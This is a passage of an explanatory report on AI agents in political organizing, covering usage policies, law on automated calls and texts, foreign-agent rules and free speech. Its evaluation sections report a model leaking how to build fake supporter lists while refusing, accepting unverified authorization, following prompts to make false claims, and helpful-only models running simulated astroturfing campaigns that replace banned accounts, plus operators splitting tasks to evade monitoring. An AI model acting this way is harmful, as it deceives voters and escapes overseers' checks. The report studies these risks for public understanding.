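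OpenAI's usage policies prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include housing, legal matters and essential government services, but not politics. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. Inviting someone to a hearing would not normally qualify, but filing a legal complaint against a landlord in a neighbour's name could.

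Anthropic's equivalent rule could affect the tenant's campaign as soon as people reply. If a neighbour asks, "Can he evict me if I speak?", the agent may explain in general terms what the law says about retaliation. If it applies the law to the neighbour's lease and tells her what to do, it is giving legal advice, and a qualified person must review the answer before she receives it. The tenant could be that reviewer only if she had the necessary training or experience and any licence the law requires. The agent would do better to give the neighbour the number of a legal aid office.

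Product rules and usage policies cannot anticipate every situation, so companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI's election statement cites a Model Spec principle that ChatGPT should be objective by default and should not manipulate users or conceal relevant facts to steer them. This helps someone who asks ChatGPT about a rent rule, but it is less clear how it applies to a neighbour who receives a one-sided appeal from somebody else's AI agent, because she isn't the user.

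Anthropic's constitution holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts without instructions, so an agent has less freedom to contact the neighbours on its own initiative than at the tenant's request. The constitution also tells Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). In delegated work, this should mean that the landlords' association gets the same help with honest invitations as the tenant does.

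### What Claude refuses to do

Written rules matter only if the models or the companies' monitoring systems apply them. Anthropic tests its models with 600 election-related prompts. Half are harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests to create campaign content. A model can therefore pass by doing work that OpenAI would prohibit in some cases. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts.

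Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company or developer gives a model), Mythos 5.1 refused 99.67% of the harmful requests and none of the legitimate ones. If a model refuses none of 300 requests, its true refusal rate for similar requests is probably below 1%.

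The model did less well in longer conversations, where it responded appropriately in 90% of test cases. One simulated user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with invented identities, giving a new justification each time. The model kept declining, but its refusals described how to construct such a list.

The system card also reports a test more directly relevant to delegated mobilization, in which Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The model refused about 86%, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, but the results suggest that a model is less reliable when it has tools than when it answers a single question about an election.

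Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A user could exploit this to forge letters by saying that all 40 neighbours had agreed. The model was also more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts telling it to make false claims that it judged fairly harmless. This matters for texting agents because campaigns write their instructions and may have their own idea of which falsehoods are harmless.

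Refusing too much would also be a failure, since it would deny the tenant help with a lawful campaign. The nearest evidence in the system card is a test of political even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides, including requests to argue for a position. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1% for the earlier Mythos 5. Like the 300 legitimate election prompts, this test measures whether the model will discuss or write about politics, so a model could do well on both and still refuse to send 300 invitations.

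Anthropic already tests whether its coding agents refuse malicious tasks and help with legitimate ones. The test includes 61 malicious tasks and 61 legitimate or dual-use ones, and Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate or dual-use tasks 98.4% of the time. A similar test for political organizing would ask an agent to fill a council hearing using one real account and a list of willing supporters. Researchers could then count how often the agent refused and how often it agreed but invented support.

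Real requests that break the election rules appear to be rare. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in September 2026 and found violations in about 0.002% of them, or about five conversations, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026). This figure does not measure the extent of influence operations, because one operator can produce thousands of posts in a few sessions, and a request for 50 varied posts about electricity prices may look innocent by itself.

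### Tests of autonomous influence campaigns

In April 2026, Anthropic reported its first tests of whether a model could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when they had their usual training and safeguards. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

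It has since revised the test. The model now has to run a campaign lasting several simulated weeks in a simulated environment with multiple social media platforms. It can create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track how they perform. The environment bans some of the accounts and limits how often the model can post, to test whether the model can adapt.

Anthropic tests the model in two scenarios. In the first, the model must run an astroturfing campaign to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the second, it must identify divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. Harder levels involve more fake personas, a different set of platforms and a different campaign length.

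Anthropic measures what a model could do if misused by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the median score out of 32 at the highest difficulty.

| Helpful-only model | Reducing turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

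Mythos 5.1 scored about 90% of the maximum in both scenarios, so the test no longer distinguishes well between the most capable models. Anthropic associates scores in this range with the higher of its two risk levels for manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over time without their noticing.

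Anthropic calls the result inconclusive, partly because Claude models also played the people the campaign was trying to influence. The scores are better evidence that the model can carry out the tasks of running a campaign, such as replacing banned accounts and changing tactics when posts fail. Real operations have had trouble attracting readers, and this test cannot show whether a more capable model would solve that problem.

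The fully trained versions of the models refused to take part in either scenario. This suggests that they would refuse users who openly ask for voter suppression, but a careful operator would not describe the whole plan. The person behind the Kenyan posts, for example, used Claude only to write them. To catch someone who divides the work this way, a company has to connect requests from many sessions, which a model cannot do if it processes only one. Anthropic uses automated classifiers and a team of investigators for this.

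## What the law requires of automated political contact

Unlike a company's usage policy, the law applies to a campaign whichever model it uses. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws before AI agents existed, and neither the United States nor the European Union has a statute specifically on mobilization by agents. The tenant's duties therefore depend on whether her agent phones people, writes to them online, spends money or gathers a crowd.

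### Consent for calls and texts

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calling a mobile phone with an autodialer, or with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the person has agreed beforehand or there is an emergency. Political calls are not exempt. A campaign may make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

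The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the Act. Its February 2024 ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, treats AI-generated voices as artificial. Inside Global Tech (2024) notes that the Act's restriction on artificial voices applies even when a live agent on the line controls the voice.

The tenant could owe $150,000 if her agent phoned 300 neighbours on their mobiles in a synthetic voice without their consent, but probably nothing if it texted them the same words. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) points out that the ruling does not require consent for using AI to write a text, and a federal appeals court held in 2023 that a text message is not a "voice". Whether a text needs consent therefore depends on whether an autodialer sent it.

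FCC guidance quoted in WQAD's *Can political campaigns legally text you without permission?* allows political texts without consent if the sender does not use autodialing technology. For years campaigns avoided the autodialer rule by using vendors' platforms on which a volunteer sends each text individually. One vendor's spokesperson told WQAD that the more important feature was a real person at the other end who could hold a conversation. With the texting agents of 2026, software writes the replies instead, even when a person sends the first text.

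An AI reply does not fit the exception for manually sent texts because no person sends it, but it probably does not need the exception. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the term "autodialer" to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Equipment that texts a stored list of voters falls outside that definition, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tired of text spam from political fundraisers?* (2024) explains. An AI reply is even further from random dialing because it goes to someone who has just written to the campaign, and that person has arguably invited an answer. By the same reasoning, a campaign could let software send the opening texts too. Keeping a human sender is a precaution against state laws and against courts that might read the Act differently.

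The law firm Steptoe (2026) describes a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, under which trial judges in private lawsuits no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A judge could now reject the FCC's ruling that AI voices are "artificial", though it is hard to see what an artificial voice would be if a synthetic one did not count.

Some judges have already used this freedom in cases about text messages. Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not 'Telephone Calls' Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026) reports that in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* an appeals court ruled that people cannot sue over texts under the part of the Act that protects numbers on the Do Not Call Registry. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the decision binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin and leaves the autodialer rule and state laws in place. The ruling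 changes little for campaigns, because the registry never covered political messages.

Where the law requires consent, people can also withdraw it. Kelley Drye, another law firm, lists replies that the FCC always accepts as a withdrawal, including "stop", "quit" and "unsubscribe". Convos says its agent can also recognize an opt-out from context. A sender using such an agent has less excuse for ignoring "please leave me out of this" than one using a keyword filter.

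### The New Hampshire robocall and the rules that stalled

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the imitation. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The FCC released its ruling on AI voices 18 days later.

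The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May and made it final in September. It based the fine on the false caller ID, which an older law prohibited. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. The case is weaker evidence of how regulators will treat AI than its fame suggests, because the fine would have been just as lawful if Kramer had hired a human impressionist, and because the calls played a recording that could not respond to anyone.

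In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules specifically for AI, which it published for comment that September (FCC 2024). The proposed definition of an "AI-generated call" included texts, according to JD Supra. Callers would have had to mention AI when they asked for consent and again during the call. The proposal also exempted people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls. Without such an exemption, someone who speaks through a synthesizer may technically need consent before calling a friend's mobile phone.

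No final rule appears to have followed. Under Brendan Carr, who became chairman in January 2025, the FCC has concentrated on phone companies. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, supported making providers vet their customers more carefully, and in July the FCC (2026) proposed stricter filing requirements for providers. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* listed, among other bills pending in Congress, one that would require disclosure of AI in robocalls.

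Adopting the 2024 proposal would not have closed the largest gap, which is campaign agents that work from a voter list. *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024) describes the proposal's consent requirement as covering artificial voices and autodialed texts, and these agents use neither.

### Bots that write online

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, was the first American statute on the subject. As originally passed, it prohibited using a bot to communicate with a Californian online with the intent to mislead that person about whether it was a bot, if the purpose was to deceive them about the content of the message and so influence a vote or sell something. Users who disclosed the bot were not liable.

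The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, automated, so an account that a person and an agent share may not qualify. It covers votes in elections, not a hearing on a rent rule. It also defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, which fits a social network much better than a private text message. In *My First Encounter With a Political Spambot*, Bedor cites the law in connection with texts he received from "Emma", but warns that his reading of it is amateur. A prosecutor would first have to show that the law covers text messages.

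Newer state laws mostly address other uses of AI. Utah and Maine require some chatbots to identify themselves, but only in dealings with consumers. California's SB 243, a 2025 law, covers companion chatbots, and Bedor considers it a poor fit for political outreach. More than half the states regulate deceptive AI images, audio or video in elections, but those laws do little about honest-looking text conversations. California's new law on AI-generated public comments, discussed earlier, comes closer to covering mobilization. On the state's usual schedule for new statutes, it would take effect on January 1, 2027.

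Federal law restricts amplification even less. Since October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission has prohibited buying fake followers and similar signs of influence for commercial purposes. A landlords' association would violate that rule by buying 5,000 fake followers to sell flats, but the rule probably does not apply if the association buys them to make its opposition to rent control look popular.

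### What applies in the European Union

The EU requires disclosure more generally. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but left this duty in place. The duty would apply to an agent that answers neighbours' questions about a hearing, whether or not there is an election. It falls on the company that provides the system, and a tenant in Dublin who uses an agent for her own unpaid campaign would have no separate duty under the article.

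Article 50 also covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce such text must disclose that they did, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A union whose agent publishes posts about rents under a standing instruction would have to label them, unless a union officer checked and took responsibility for every post. Approving each message therefore has a legal effect under the Act that it mostly lacks under American law.

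The Act classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so they will face stricter duties, including risk management and human oversight. The amendment has moved these duties to December 2, 2027. The category excludes tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as campaign logistics software. It would cover a texting agent sold to persuade voters, but not a shift planner. General-purpose agents such as Muse are harder to classify because the test is what the provider intends the system to do.

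The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025, focuses on who sponsors a message more than on whether a machine sends it. It covers paid messages, and some that an organization produces in-house, if their purpose is to influence an election, a referendum or the making of laws and rules, down to the local level. Each message must carry a label identifying it as a political advertisement and naming its sponsor. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are exempt. The Dublin tenant could therefore write to her neighbours without labelling her messages, but a landlords' association that hired a firm to run a similar campaign would have to label them.

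The regulation also limits the targeting of online political advertisements. An advertiser may use someone's personal data only if it collected the data from that person and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The advertiser may not profile people by their political opinions. A campaign could hardly use a purchased list and a 0-to-100 support score under these rules. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, which gives campaigns a stronger reason to rely on unpaid posts and on agents to spread them.

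General data protection law also applies. A list of neighbours who support a rent rule reveals political opinions, which the EU protects more strictly than names and phone numbers. A tenants' union would need a legal basis, such as explicit consent, to keep such a list in an agent's memory.

### Money and lobbying

American campaign finance law has few rules about how a campaign produces its messages. For example, Jefferson Rising, a political action committee, reported in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that it paid SparkFire Technologies $110,335 in the summer of 2026 for "SMS messaging" about James Talarico, a candidate in Texas. SparkFire sells AI-written text conversations, but the report does not indicate whether AI wrote these messages.

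AI agents could get around the rules on naming a message's sponsor. A federal political committee must say who paid for an email if it sends more than 500 "substantially similar" ones, and a comparable test applies to phone banks. Emails that differ only in the recipient's name, occupation or location still count as substantially similar. But an agent can make a different argument to each of 10,000 people, and the committee could claim that no two of those emails are substantially similar. Regulators might respond that the emails all came from one instruction. The question appears to be unsettled, and counting all messages sent under the same instruction would avoid it.

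Federal rules generally do not count an individual's unpaid political activity on the internet as a contribution, even when she uses her own software. A volunteer whose agent emails her friends about a Senate candidate probably has nothing to report. An AI company that gave the candidate free use of agents it charges everyone else for would be making a corporate contribution, which federal law prohibits. State law governs ballot measures. In California, a tenants' group that raised $2,000 in a year to pass one would have to register as a committee.

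Under federal law, a person counts as a lobbyist only if a client pays them, they contact officials more than once, and lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they spend working for that client over three months. A consultant whose AI agent writes to every member of Congress might spend only ten minutes on the task, and so could fall below that time threshold. The law also does not treat appeals to the public as lobbying contacts. If a firm like CiviClick generated 20,000 letters to a federal agency, that work alone would not require anyone to register, although some states, such as Washington, require disclosure of such campaigns.

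### "Emma" and "John" from Friends for Peace

From late 2025, Americans received texts asking for their views on Israel. Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* describes an exchange in which "John with Friends for Peace" offered to listen to a woman in Alabama. Over three days, he defended the American alliance with Israel and sent her a video claiming that footage of suffering in Gaza was fabricated. The publication could not find an organization by that name. It traced the video to Clock Tower X, a firm owned by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) had reported that the firm began working for the Israeli government in September 2025.

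Official filings confirm much of this. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register and disclose their activities and payments, so that the public can judge what they say with that in mind (Justice Department, *Foreign Agents Registration Act*). Clock Tower X (2026) stated in a June filing that it supports a nationwide American campaign against antisemitism, for which Israel hired the advertising company Havas. The attached payment schedule lists $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total.

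Other filings connect Clock Tower X to the texts. Several recipients got links to a website called Allyvia. In February, Clock Tower X filed a page from that site with a notice that the firm distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel. A page it filed in March has the name "Friends for Peace" in its footer.

The June filing describes its payments as digital advertising and doesn't mention texting or SparkFire. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) found $6 million in payments to SparkFire in another disclosure document. The Justice Department's index shows that Clock Tower X filed a supplemental statement on May 18, ten days before that article appeared. Hindustan Times' *Israel’s $50 Million Experiment to Change U.S. Public Opinion* puts the payments at $6.5 million by mid-May and the number of texts in the millions.

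Nobody outside the operation has established how much of the conversation was automated. SparkFire says human team members take part throughout and interact directly with recipients. The artist Beth Surdut told the sender she didn't think it was a real person, and says it tried to convince her otherwise. Bedor pretended to be a confused grandparent, and Emma played along. He got some answers quickly and others after several hours, which would fit a person approving drafts.

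The degree of automation hardly matters under the foreign-agent law. Registered agents must put a conspicuous statement on the material they distribute, naming the foreign government behind it. The websites linked in the texts carried this statement at the bottom, where people who read only the texts would not see it. A lawyer who specializes in the law told Responsible Statecraft that, if Clock Tower X was behind the texts, each text should have carried the statement too. At least one conversation did acknowledge the State of Israel, but several recipients did not know who was writing to them.

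Enforcement is unlikely to be severe. The same lawyer expected a letter asking the firm to comply. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) reports that the Justice Department played down enforcement in 2025 and limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Some states, including Texas and Oklahoma, have passed their own versions of the act, according to Inside Political Law. None of these laws would have required Emma to disclose that it was software.

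### Who organized the protest

If the tenant's agent gathers a crowd and someone in it throws a stone, the injured person may sue the organizer. The leading case, *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), strongly protects organizers. In 1966 Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants, and some supporters enforced it with violence and threats. The merchants sued, and the state courts held the organizers and participants liable for their losses. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that people are not liable for violence merely because they belong to a group whose other members commit it. A leader is liable if he "authorized, directed, or ratified" specific unlawful acts, or if his speech was likely to incite immediate lawlessness and he intended that result.

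*Mckesson v. Doe* tested that protection. In 2016 the activist DeRay Mckesson allegedly led protesters onto a highway in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, where an unidentified person threw a hard object that seriously injured a police officer. Nobody claimed that Mckesson had thrown it or told anyone to. The officer argued that Mckesson had been negligent, because a confrontation was foreseeable once the crowd blocked the road. A federal appeals court accepted this theory in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that a recent decision on threats had made clear that negligence is not enough to hold someone liable for incitement. A trial judge ruled for Mckesson that July, but the appeals court's theory still applies in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas.

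These two standards lead to different results when an agent has arranged the event. Suppose the tenant tells her agent to get people to a march, and it chooses a route across a busy road without her knowledge. Under *Claiborne*, she authorized the march but did not direct or approve blocking traffic. If she reads the route in her agent's sent mail and leaves it unchanged, a plaintiff could argue that she ratified it. Under a negligence standard, she might be liable even if she never looked, because a careful organizer would have checked.

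Courts cannot treat the agent itself as the organizer because it has no legal personality. If the agent acted on its own initiative, the tenant may not have organized anything, and a plaintiff would have more reason to sue the company that built it. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the case.

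In practice, paperwork may settle who is responsible. Cities usually want a named person on a permit, and a hall's owner wants somebody's signature on the rental agreement. In nearly every American state, software can also bind its user to a contract, even if nobody reviewed the terms. A lawyer will look first for the person who signed or whose account the agent used.

### What free speech protects

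In 1988, Margaret McIntyre used her home computer to write leaflets opposing a school tax. She handed them out at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio, signing some only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for omitting her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the naming requirement and held that the First Amendment protects anonymous leaflets. The Court explained that an author may fear retaliation or may want readers to judge the argument without knowing who made it.

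A law that required the tenant to sign every message her agent sends would face the same objection. A law that required the agent to disclose that it is software would be easier to defend, because it would not reveal who she is. Enforcing it could still threaten her anonymity, since a person accused of being a bot may have to identify herself to prove she is human. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this concern about an early draft of California's bot law, and legislators removed the provisions on how platforms should handle reports of suspected bots.

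Large sponsors have less protection from disclosure rules. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court let corporations spend freely on election speech but upheld, by eight votes to one, the rules requiring them to disclose who paid. The Court's decisions leave room to treat a tenant's leaflet differently from an advertising campaign by landlords, but the Court has not said how it would treat an individual who uses a capable agent to reach a million people.

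Courts tend to uphold restrictions on a method of contact more readily than restrictions on what people say. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants who wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones challenged the ban on such calls. The Supreme Court agreed that Congress had unconstitutionally favoured calls about government debts, but it removed the exception for those calls and left the ban standing, so the consultants still could not make theirs. By contrast, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections in August 2025 because it restricted too much protected speech, including satire.

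A limit on unsolicited automated messages on every subject would resemble the robocall ban, but a limit only on messages about elections would single out political speech, which the Constitution protects most strongly. Courts have not resolved whether an AI model's output is itself protected speech, but they may seldom need to do so here, because the tenant has her own right to invite people to a hearing and is using the agent to do it.

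### Rules and gaps for each task

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Task | United States | European Union | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass outreach | Consent for AI voices on mobile phones; usually none for texts sent from a list; sponsor disclosure for some election messages; labels on foreign governments' material | Disclosure of AI in conversations; sponsor labels and targeting limits for political advertising | No general federal duty to disclose AI in texts; individually written messages may avoid tests based on similarity |
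| Volunteer coordination | The same consent rules for calls and texts | Disclosure of AI; strict protection of data on political opinions | Few American limits on what an agent records about volunteers |
| Logistics | Contract and permit rules; organizers' liability | National rules on contracts and assemblies; logistics tools fall outside the AI Act's high-risk election category | No settled answer on who organized an event that an agent started |
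| Amplification | California's ban on deceptive bots that seek votes; federal ban on buying fake followers for commerce | Labels on some AI-written public-interest text; sponsor labels on paid posts | Fake support on issues outside elections often escapes American law; unpaid coordination is hard to classify in the EU |
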